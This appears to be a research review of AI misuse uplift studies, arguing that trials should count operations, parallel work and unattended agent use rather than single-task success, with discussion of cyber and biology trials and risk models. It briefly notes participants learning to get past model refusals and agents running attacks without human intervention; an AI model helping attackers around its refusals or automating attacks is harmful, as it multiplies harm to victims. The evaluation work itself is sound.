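# Designing AI uplift studies to measure throughput and automation, not only success on a single task

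## What an uplift study measures and what critics say it misses

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give the system to one group, withhold it from a comparable group, and compare how both do on the same work. Developers and governments use such studies to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Studies of misuse typically have a single-task design, in which each participant attempts one task, or one fixed sequence of tasks, and the researchers mainly score whether the participant completes it.

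People who misuse AI may also gain by attacking more targets in a week, working on several at once, or leaving AI agents (systems that take actions with tools over many steps) running while they do something else. An uplift study's design determines whether it can measure these gains.

### The parts of a trial

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the method as measuring the effect of AI access or use on human performance on a task, relative to a control group. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. All but one of the 16 studies discussed were randomised controlled trials with at least two arms, the groups to which researchers assign participants by chance. Chance assignment matters because people differ in skill, motivation and practice with AI. With enough participants, these differences roughly even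 out between the arms, so researchers can attribute a remaining gap in results to the AI. Paskov and colleagues note that "uplift" is a slight misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement.

For example, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and set them five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to an arm with large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) and 76 to an arm with the internet only. Both arms worked in the same kind of laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

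The control group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the researchers blocked LLMs on its members' devices and on the network. The trial estimates what AI adds to these resources, which is less than what it would add for people without them. Keeping AI away from a control group is also harder than keeping an experimental drug away from one. Four of the group's 76 members admitted to occasionally using AI tools for study help, though excluding them did not change any conclusion.

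Before the trial, the researchers registered a primary outcome of whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of 77 participants did so with LLMs (5.2%) and five of 76 without (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is consistent with LLMs greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

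*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a template sentence for reporting such a result, with slots for the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the human outcome, the comparison and the period. For this trial, the sentence would be roughly, "Among novices in a laboratory, access to mid-2025 LLMs multiplied the rate of completing the core sequence by an estimated 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks." Researchers choose everything in the template except the effect size. The dispute over single-task designs is mostly about which outcome to measure.

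### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose one number as the main measure of what a model adds to a person's capacity for harm:

U = (performance of human with AI) / (performance of human alone)

Suppose 20 of 100 participants complete a task with AI and 8 of 100 complete it without AI. Then U, the ratio of the two success rates, is 0.20 / 0.08 = 2.5. A value of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a value below 1 means that people did worse with it.

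If nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has enabled someone to do something they could not do at all without it, and hold that it warrants the highest level of scrutiny. The flag needs careful interpretation in small samples. If none of 20 unaided participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, by the usual 95% bound. Ratios of rare events are also unstable. Two more completions in the LLM arm of the biology trial would have raised its ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

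The formula also works with measures other than success rates. Vaccaro and colleagues say that the base measure may be a percentage of correct answers, a quality score or "items processed per minute". If nine in ten people complete a certain task whether or not they have AI, then U = 1 for completion. If the same people have a week and a queue of such tasks, and finish two each without AI and eight each with it, then U = 4 for output. A study that measures only completion would miss this difference because of the outcome it measures, not because it uses a ratio.

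### Volume, parallelism and unattended operation

The full criticism combines points that different writers have made separately. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists three kinds of risk from AI in cyberattacks: capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks; throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks; and the risks specific to autonomous systems. It describes an uplift study as a test of how much AI improves a user's task performance. Such a test suits capability uplift well but the other two poorly.

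The distinction mattered in practice even with weak models. Rodriguez and colleagues tested one of Google's own models, Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, which solved 12 of their 50 challenges and none of the hard ones. They judged it incapable of carrying out an entire attack. Yet from those results and records of attempted misuse, they concluded that AI was already giving attackers "greater speed, scale, and throughput". Their verdict on capability is long out of date, but their work is still useful as evidence that people could gain output from AI before they gained much new ability.

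Volume is the number of operations one person completes, where an operation is one complete attempt against one target. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats an increase in the number of attacks, or "volume uplift", separately from the chance that any one attack succeeds. A yes/no endpoint records only whether a participant finished at least one operation in the time allowed, so someone who could finish ten gets the same score as someone who barely finishes one. If everyone in the internet arm could finish one operation and everyone in the AI arm could finish ten, both arms would have a 100% success rate and the trial would report a ratio of 1.

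Timing participants captures some of what a study misses if it records only whether they complete a task. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the research institute RAND in which 157 people attempted chains of cybersecurity challenges. The main outcome was completion, but the trial also compared speed. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison includes only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished, so the two groups may differ in more than their access to AI, despite random assignment. Using the figure to estimate how many operations someone could complete in a given period also requires assuming that each target is about as hard as the last, that the operator (the human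 who directs the work) does not tire, and that operations do not overlap.

Overlap, or parallelism, is the number of operations one person runs at once. *Offense at Scale*, a post by the security company Irregular, argues that defenders have long relied on "attacker scarcity", meaning that skilled attacks take rare expertise and a lot of time, which limits how many targets come under serious pressure at once. A study that gives people one task at a time cannot measure overlap, and it can even get the direction of AI's effect wrong. Suppose an unaided operator needs six hours per operation and does them one after another. With AI, each operation takes ten hours, but the operator runs five at once and so finishes one every two hours on average, three times the earlier output. A researcher who timed a single operation would have recorded a slowdown from six hours to ten.

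Not every trial restricts participants to one task at a time. Hong and colleagues let participants work on several laboratory tasks in parallel once they had passed a preliminary task and met certain ordering requirements. Because of this, the researchers treat time to completion as a rough sign of efficiency across the whole workflow. But the parallel tasks were parts of the same project, and participants could not score for finishing the project twice.

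Unattended operation is work that an agent continues while no human watches or steers it. In a trial built around a chatbot, the participant reads the answers, decides what to do and carries it out, so the trial cannot show how little human involvement the work needed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes attackers handing control of an attack to an AI system, which removes the human bottleneck on launching attacks. It suggests that attackers may soon act as managers who only name targets and objectives. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports a similar gap in threat intelligence. It could sort all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity into the categories of ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attacker techniques, but the catalogue has no entry yet for an AI system that runs an attack without human intervention.

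RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of the size of the gap. It gave Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on a computer by itself, the challenges that human participants had mostly failed with up to eight hours to work on them. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than US$20 in total, while the humans did little beyond simple prompting and dealing with hung processes. The models were also newer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of removing the human from the effect of a better model. It does show that a result about people using chatbots can be a very poor guide to what people can do with agents.

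Some developers' safety frameworks use uplift studies to measure success on a single task. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework in which the studies test whether a model helps a human "execute a specific type of attack". The same framework sets its cyber risk threshold at a model that would enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, but a trial on one specific attack does not measure that automation.

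### The case for one task

Defenders of the single-task design can argue that it makes causes easier to identify, because a difference between the arms has few possible explanations when everyone attempts the same task under the same conditions. A count of operations depends on skill, speed, stamina and the choice of targets, and AI could affect each of these differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also warns against metrics such as speed, which can rise without any real gain in human skill. That warning applies when researchers want to measure skill. But when they want to know how many victims one person can reach, a well-identified effect on task completion is what the same paper calls "a credible answer to the wrong question", because speed also affects that number.

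Uplift studies are also expensive. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the biology trial at $1.9 million, with four people working on little else for over a year. METR considers skilled staff a tighter constraint than money, and notes that adding another AI model to a trial is cheap once the participants are there. Adding more operations per participant is more expensive, because each one takes more hours from every participant and, in cybersecurity, requires another prepared target. Researchers also can't simply rerun a study when a new model appears, because they would have to recruit a new group of people, as one expert told Paskov and colleagues.

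The most substantial argument is about what a study should test. According to METR, the biology trial tested whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. For a weapon that could kill on a large scale, that is close to the right test, because a single success would be a catastrophe and a second would hardly change the assessment. It also comes before any question about scale, since nobody can scale up an operation they cannot complete once. More activity also does not necessarily cause more damage or, in the words of a Lawfare article on AI-powered cyberattacks, "Efficiency does not equal effectiveness".

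This defence is strong for biological weapons but much weaker for fraud, extortion and data theft, where the harm adds up over many victims and where plenty of attackers can already complete one operation unaided. METR says that the trial directly addressed only one threat model. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that researchers have to constrain the pathways they study "in order to be able to study anything at all", and that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on the others.

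*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a study should not rest on a single yes/no inference, and recommends recording errors and progress at each stage of a protocol that fits an explicit risk model. Hong and colleagues similarly tracked 22 steps and found that participants with LLMs were ahead at 21 of them, an advantage the completion rate did not show. These measures show how far people get with one project, but not how many projects a person could run.

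### Whether anyone has counted operations per operator

No known published misuse trial uses operations per operator as its main outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, which measure outcomes such as task scores, accuracy, the viability of a plan or completion of a challenge, and one also recorded time. The later comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and includes similar findings, such as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for novices. Neither review settles the question for cybersecurity, since only one of the nine evaluations is a cyber trial and a phishing or penetration-testing experiment that counts completed operations may exist outside both lists.

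This kind of counting is feasible in harmless work. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tests a tool that helps programmers supervise several AI coding agents at once. Participants completed an average of 5.69 programming tickets with the tool and 4.19 without it, and kept about one more agent busy. Both conditions included AI agents, so the difference measures the effect of the tool, not of AI itself. There were only six tickets, and 14 of the 16 participants finished all of them with the tool, so the count doesn't measure how many more they would have completed. A misuse trial would have to avoid this limit.

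## Risk models that separate success rate from number of attacks

To estimate the yearly harm from a type of cyberattack, analysts need to know how often criminals attempt it as well as how often they succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the AI risk organisation SaferAI and elsewhere released in December 2025, is one of the first attempts to estimate both for attackers who use AI. It breaks expected harm into four factors:

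expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

Murray and colleagues' fullest example is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. For a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, they assume 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang per year, a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of harm per success, which multiply to $102 million a year. Each "actor" in the model is a gang of about ten people, so 200 attempts is only about 20 per person. Anyone using results from a trial of individual operators in this model would first have to convert them to the gang level.

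The probability of success is also a product. The model divides an attack into tactics from the ATT&CK catalogue and assumes that the attacker must succeed at every one, with each probability conditional on success at the step before. In the ransomware baseline, the chance is 60% for getting into the network, 50% for running malicious code and 90% for collecting data, but across all the steps the attack succeeds only about one time in 16. A single-task trial can improve the estimate for the whole attack or for one step, but it doesn't provide an estimate for the figure of 200.

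### How the researchers estimated the factors

Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs redirecting invoice payments to a leading state's cyber unit stealing weapons designs. They set the baselines using data from security companies, law enforcement and the media, and had an expert review each one.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges (contained security puzzles that end with finding a hidden string), and BountyBench consists of real software vulnerabilities. They asked experts to estimate each factor if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones.

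Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, did this for the ransomware scenario in a modified Delphi study. Each expert estimated the factors alone, discussed the reasoning with the others in a workshop, and then estimated again. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert gave 50 estimates, along with ranges and reasons. Because this took so much work, the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles and asked it for the same estimates. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

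A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates by repeating the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each repetition selects one expert, draws a value for every factor from a distribution fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

The experts inferred the number of attempts per gang from BountyBench, where a model works on one vulnerability at a time, rather than from observations of how many attacks someone with AI can run. The formula separates the number of attacks from the success rate, but the evidence for both comes from tests of single tasks.

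### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues define two of their three kinds of uplift as ratios:

efficacy uplift = probability of success with AI / probability of success without AI

volume uplift = (attempts per actor × actors, with AI) / (attempts per actor × actors, without AI)

AI can increase the number of attacks by helping existing attackers carry out more of them or by enabling new attackers. An experiment that counts operations per operator can measure only the first effect.

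Target uplift is the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. The researchers have no formula for target uplift and look for it by comparing pairs of scenarios, such as ransomware attacks on small and large companies.

Efficacy and volume can move in opposite directions. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 actors and each successful attack causes $100,000 of harm.

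| Invented case | Attempts per actor | Success rate | Successful attacks | Expected harm | Efficacy uplift | Volume uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 5% | 50 | $5 million | 1 | 1 |
| AI raises the success rate | 10 | 6% | 60 | $6 million | 1.2 | 1 |
| AI raises the number of attempts | 60 | 3% | 180 | $18 million | 0.6 | 6 |

In the last case, a single-task trial would show negative uplift because participants with AI succeed less often, yet harm has risen to 3.6 times its original level. If harm per success stays the same, total harm rises whenever volume uplift exceeds 1 divided by efficacy uplift. With success down to 3%, any actor who makes more than about 17 attempts does more harm than before.

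A success rate cannot exceed 100%, but the number of attacks has no such limit. AI can multiply a 5% baseline success rate by at most 20, and a 50% baseline by at most 2. Where attackers already succeed often, a large increase in harm has to come from more attacks or more harm per attack.

### Which factor drives the increase

With the best AI available in October 2025, modelled harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues divided the credit among the factors using Shapley values, a method for attributing a joint result to its parts. Because the factors multiply, each factor's credit depends on the logarithm of its multiplier, so doubling the number of attempts counts as much as doubling the success rate.

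No single factor was the main driver in every scenario. Volume uplift was largest for amateur phishing and for data theft with purchased passwords. In the data theft scenario, harm rose even though the probability of success did not, so a trial that measured only success would have missed the increase. For ransomware against large companies, the probability of success rose but expected harm fell, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead attackers about the ransom. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell.

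Some of these falls may be artefacts of the ranges the simulated experts gave. These were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which lowers the average even when the most likely value hardly changes.

The evidence for target uplift was mixed. AI brought more gangs into ransomware attacks on small companies but few into attacks on large ones. For sabotage of power utilities, the number of actors grew faster for large utilities, while the number of successful attacks grew faster for small ones.

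Attempts per actor was never the largest driver in any scenario, but this is weak evidence against counting operations because it rests mostly on the simulated experts' estimates. For the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. Even for an AI system that could solve every benchmark task, the simulated experts' most likely value was about 250 attempts per gang, up from 200, and the 90% range of 72 to 712 is too wide to show that volume matters little.

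The simulated experts' reasons are more informative than their numbers. These experts expected the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure to limit attackers. In the human experts' workshop, some similarly doubted that gangs would want to launch many more attacks, given the attention they would attract. Others argued that finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits takes most of a gang's time, so AI that does this work would allow many more attacks. An experiment can show how many operations a person can run, but it provides much less evidence about how many a criminal would choose to run.

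### Disagreement about quantities

The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors or the harm per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities were much lower, which helped to produce a gap between the two groups' estimates of total harm that could exceed a factor of ten.

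This is a reason to measure quantities, because measurements are more useful where informed people disagree more. However, Murray and colleagues point out that estimates of quantities could be more spread out only because probabilities cannot exceed 1, while quantities have no upper limit. They also found that all four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty in total harm across the nine scenarios, so better estimates of attempts per actor would help but leave most of that uncertainty in place.

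The researchers say that measuring the factors directly would be ideal, and give the example of a controlled study "comparing attack success rates with and without AI assistance". Such a study would measure success rate, the factor on which their experts already agreed most.

They also warn against basing decisions on their numbers without further validation. They consider the results illustrative and suitable for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to look at first. Information about failed attacks and the size of criminal groups is scarce, so even the baselines are uncertain.

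### Where AI removes a cost

A second approach starts with the time, money and skill an attack requires. In their March 2025 framework for Google DeepMind, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could drastically reduce these requirements for stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. Finding a previously unknown vulnerability, for example, can take an expert months.

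"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" compares its method to measuring inflation, tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as statisticians track the price of a basket of goods. The researchers used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident data, to choose seven archetypes: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of traffic, two common kinds of attack on websites, and attacks through unknown vulnerabilities. For each archetype, they looked for bottlenecks, the phases that are hard or expensive for the attacker, and chose tests of whether AI could make those phases cheaper.

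To check the bottlenecks, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses needed for each phase of repeating 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and SolarWinds, without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars and called any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck. Preparing the malware or exploit, which they call weaponisation, averaged about 36% of the total, and reconnaissance about 19%.

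These shares describe the effort needed for one attack, so they can mislead readers about volume. In another invented example, an attacker has 200 hours, spends 40 building a reusable tool, and then spends 8 on each target. The tool accounts for 83% of the hours in the first attack, and the attacker can reach 20 targets. If AI builds the tool instantly, the attacker can reach 25 targets, a quarter more. If AI instead cuts the work per target from 8 hours to 2, the attacker can reach 80, four times as many, even though that work was only 17% of the first attack.

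Rodriguez and colleagues include scalability, the ability to repeat a task across several targets, among their proposed measures, alongside completion time, success rate and the skill required. But the test results they report are the percentages of individual challenges that the model solved. The 13 attacks also don't represent everyday crime well, because the researchers chose them for their exceptional impact.

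### Scalable and targeted attacks

The distinction between one-off costs and costs per target is older than generative AI. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a 2010 paper on the economics of online crime, calls an attack scalable if its cost hardly depends on how many people it targets, as with a mass email. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim. Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people, so a targeted attacker has to compensate by finding victims who are worth much more than average. That works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can tell who they are.

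In Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley explained that an attacker whose non-scalable attacks cannot match the return of scalable ones should change tactics. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) extends the argument to financially motivated crime in general. These attackers have to make a profit on average, so they need either scalable attacks or a cheap way to find good targets. Many technically possible attacks never happen because they wouldn't be profitable.

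AI could change this by making targeted attacks cheaper to repeat. Suppose a tailored attack costs $400 in labour and has a 1% chance of earning $20,000. It brings in $200 on average, so it loses money. Now suppose AI cuts the labour cost to $100 but lowers the chance of success to 0.6%. The attack now brings in $120 on average, a profit of $20. These figures are invented, but they show how an attack can become worth repeating thousands of times even as its success rate falls.

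Herley's point about finding targets also affects what counts as an operation. A trial that gives every participant a target leaves out the search for one. If that search limits an attacker, the trial will overestimate how many operations the person could run and miss any help AI gives with searching.

### When the factors depend on one another

Multiplying the four factors is valid only if each value already accounts for the others. In Murray and colleagues' model, an attack's chance of success does not fall as the gang launches more attacks. Experts could account for detection by lowering their estimate of the number of attempts, but the simulation does not calculate its effect.

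Multiplying by the number of planned attempts can greatly exaggerate the increase in harm, because some actors are caught before they finish. In the invented example with 100 actors, if each attempt carries a 2% chance of getting the actor caught and stopped for the rest of the year, someone who plans 10 attempts will make about 9.1 on average, while someone who plans 60 will make only about 35. Expected harm is then about $4.6 million without AI and $10.5 million with it, or 2.3 times as much. Using planned attempts would give 3.6 times.

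Attackers can also run out of good targets. If they start with the easiest victims, each further attempt is less likely to succeed or brings in less. Herley adds, in the summary of a talk on TV Worldwide, that independent attackers compete for the same victims, which reduces the return for all of them. Researchers therefore cannot estimate total output just by multiplying one person's output in a trial with plenty of fresh targets by the number of criminals in the world. Defenders may also respond to higher volume. Murray and colleagues do not model this response, and a trial would have to include it in its design.

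Dependence between success rate and number of attacks can also increase harm. The same researchers note that a higher success rate means attackers waste less on failed attempts, which may draw more people into that kind of crime and so increase the number of attacks.

Using averages can also misstate total harm when attackers differ. Suppose one gang makes 100 attempts with a 10% success rate and another makes 10 attempts with a 2% rate. Their expected total is 10.2 successes, but a calculation from their average attempts (55) and average success rate (6%) gives only 2 × 55 × 6% = 6.6. The experts in the ransomware study raised this issue when they discussed whom AI would help. AI might raise the average success rate by improving the weaker gangs, but those gangs may also carry out fewer attacks, so total harm would increase less than one would expect from the change in the average.

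## Randomised trials that give each participant one task

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure how much AI changes an attacker's chance of success, which risk modellers need to know. Researchers published three notable trials in the first half of 2026, on cyberattacks, laboratory biology, and biology problems solved at a computer. Participants in all three used AI models from 2025. Developers have since released much more capable ones, so the results are a poor guide to what current AI adds, but they still show what this kind of trial can and can't detect.

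### How many people succeeded

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the cyberattack trial from RAND to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave about half of the 157 participants access to AI and the rest none. They set three attack chains, each a series of challenges simulating an operation from start to finish. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

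Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. The estimates for complete chains were generally not statistically significant.

An 18-point rise is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A rise from 2% to 20% is an uplift ratio of 10, while a rise from 60% to 78% is a ratio of 1.3. A difference of this size can also arise by chance in small groups. For example, if 30% of 40 novices finished without AI and 48% of another 40 finished with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about -3 to 39 points.

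The laboratory trial had only nine completions, from about 6% of participants. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming completion rates of 40.4% with LLMs and 18.8% without, and the specialists and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 27% and 12%. They calculate that, at the completion rate observed in the internet arm, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

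Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, and estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. It also measures only success per task, so the upper end of 2.62 doesn't limit how much more work a person could get through in a month.

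*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its 57 novices answered questions about viruses and laboratory methods, wrote code for biological problems, or worked for up to 13 hours on a virology design task. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with LLMs, about three and a half times as high. A later review cites a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy from this study, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), not of accuracies.

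Only some of these comparisons were randomised. The 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds typically did one coding or design task each, with or without LLMs, and the researchers assigned the condition at random. The other ten, from fields such as English and film, worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions in a fixed pattern. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability, but someone who learns from an LLM on one question can use that knowledge on the next question they answer without one, which would make the measured effect too small.

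A likely explanation for the very different results of the two biology trials is that a model can supply most of the answer to a question on a screen but can't handle cells or pipettes. Better models don't explain the difference, because participants in the two trials used many of the same ones. In the laboratory trial, participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. The scoring also matters, because the ten people who answered written questions worked through a pool of 206 and each produced many scores, while each person in the laboratory produced a single yes or no for the primary outcome.

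### What the protocols allowed

Readers often can't tell what participants in an uplift study had to do. One expert complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers' model reports don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, calls for evaluators to disclose as much about the task design as they safely can.

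RAND's official summary of the cyberattack trial omits several of these details, as the table shows.

| What the protocol allowed | Aguirre and colleagues, cyberattacks | Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology | Zhang and colleagues, computer-based biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or agent | Questions and follow-ups to models; no agents in summary | Chatbots from three developers | Chatbots, plus a tool that researches and writes reports |
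| Attempts | Not in summary | Unlimited | One final answer per task, with a provisional answer every 30 minutes |
| Parallel work | Not in summary | Several tasks at once, subject to prerequisites; several models at once | Several models at once; a separate timer for each task |
| Time limit | Up to 8 hours for the challenges in RAND's later agent test | 39 sessions of 4 hours over 8 weeks | 1.5 to 13 hours, depending on the task |
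| Handing work over and leaving | Not in summary | No AI access outside sessions; no help from other people | Only through the report tool, at most once an hour |
| Safeguards on the models | Active | Safety classifiers off | Active |
| Main outcome | Completing a chain | Completing three core tasks | Accuracy |

Some protocols gave participants some freedom, but the scoring mostly didn't measure what they could do with it. For example, if participants have unlimited attempts, scoring only whether they ever succeed can hide the advantage of having AI. Suppose each attempt succeeds 30% of the time without AI and 50% with it, an uplift ratio of 1.67. If everyone makes five independent attempts, 83% of people without AI and 97% of those with it succeed at least once, and the ratio falls to 1.17. The group with AI needs fewer attempts per success and could have used the remaining time for other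 targets.

The written questions in Zhang and colleagues' study came closest to measuring output. Participants had a queue of questions and a timer, so researchers could in principle compare correct answers per hour, but the main results are about accuracy and confidence. LLMs made answers about 3.4 times as likely to be correct. If answers with LLMs also took half as long, people would have produced correct answers 6.8 times as fast, but if they took twice as long, only 1.7 times as fast.

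The timings would need careful treatment anyway. Most participants who answered written questions earned an hourly wage with no performance bonus, and they could stop when they thought they were making no progress, so their times would partly reflect how long they chose to spend. They also paused the timer during breaks, so a report that the AI wrote during a break would have added nothing to their recorded working time.

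The same study suggests that a trial that requires people to work alongside AI can underestimate what they would get by delegating to it. On a test of molecular biology techniques, novices with LLMs scored about 25%, while the best model scored 49% by itself. On another set of biology questions, they scored 42% and the best model 61%. Someone who had simply submitted the best model's answers would have done better with almost no work. However, participants couldn't know in advance which model would do best, and people helped on some tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with LLMs scored 28% and the best model alone 21%.

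### Two readings of a null result

When a trial finds no significant effect, AI may not have helped, or it may have helped in a way the endpoint could not measure. If few participants succeeded, the trial may also be too small to distinguish these two explanations. The data behind the main result can sometimes show which is more plausible.

The harder chains in the cyberattack trial provide little evidence about whether AI helped, because almost nobody finished them. Completion could not distinguish participants whom AI had helped most of the way from those it had not helped at all.

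The results for individual questions suggest that AI did help. For novices, uplift was greatest on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than a boost on every task. They also warn companies to expect more persistent attackers.

This pattern matters for estimates of output. If AI mainly helps people get started, much of the benefit may come only once, and AI might help less with a person's tenth operation than with their first. If it mainly keeps people from giving up, the benefit could recur with every target. A trial in which each participant works through a chain once can't distinguish these possibilities, because no one carries out a second operation to compare with the first.

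The speed results show the same pattern but are weaker. Technical participants who completed a challenge did so 1.4 times faster with AI, compared with 2.2 times for novices, and neither speedup was statistically significant.

Refusals may have reduced any gain from AI. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient. Such a delay affects a completion score only if it stops someone from finishing in time, but it would lower a count of operations whenever it left less time for other targets. The delays could also shrink with practice if people learn which requests a model will accept.

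In the laboratory trial, AI probably helped with cell culture, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing. The success rate was 68.8% with LLMs and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Participants with LLMs also needed fewer attempts and succeeded about six days earlier on average (95% interval roughly one to eleven days). That average covers everyone in each arm, including people who never succeeded, so it reflects both how quickly and how often participants succeeded. There was no significant difference in time for the full sequence or the other core tasks.

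The evidence suggests that the AI of the time did not help much with molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA. Models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with LLMs submitted their first request for materials sooner, but both arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. A study that counted all requests would have shown a gain in speed with little or no gain in correct work, so studies should count only operations that someone has checked.

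The LLM arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps, which also suggests that AI helped. Hong and colleagues estimate the probability of a positive effect at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. But the results for these steps are not independent, because the same people contribute to all of them and anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A single early advantage can therefore appear at many steps.

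Two other observations count against a large hidden benefit. Participants who used LLMs more did not do significantly better at cell culture, and people in the LLM arm became less convinced during the study that the models were helping. Both are weak evidence, because heavy users may have been those who were struggling most, and participants can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Zhang and colleagues also had one null result, on the task that lasted up to 13 hours. Participants scored 53% with LLMs and 58% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that AI would have helped most with finding the scientific paper that described the method, a step they removed by giving the paper to both groups. The result is therefore evidence about whether LLMs help people apply a paper they already have, rather than complete the whole project. The instructions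 to human participants also accidentally omitted part of one question, so the researchers did not score that question.

One response to such ambiguity is to describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing for an effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends this, arguing that statistical power and formal hypothesis testing make little sense for uplift studies. Description is useful for finding out where AI helps, as the contrast between cell culture and cloning shows. But a risk model needs an estimate of how many more attacks a person can carry out, which requires a comparison precise enough to distinguish a small increase from a large one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that well-powered studies need large samples, but says smaller ones can be informative if evaluators don't overstate their findings.

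### Constrained pathways

Even a precise null result covers only the routes to harm that the researchers chose to test. Paskov and colleagues consider this restriction defensible only if researchers specify it clearly, disclose it and match it to their research question.

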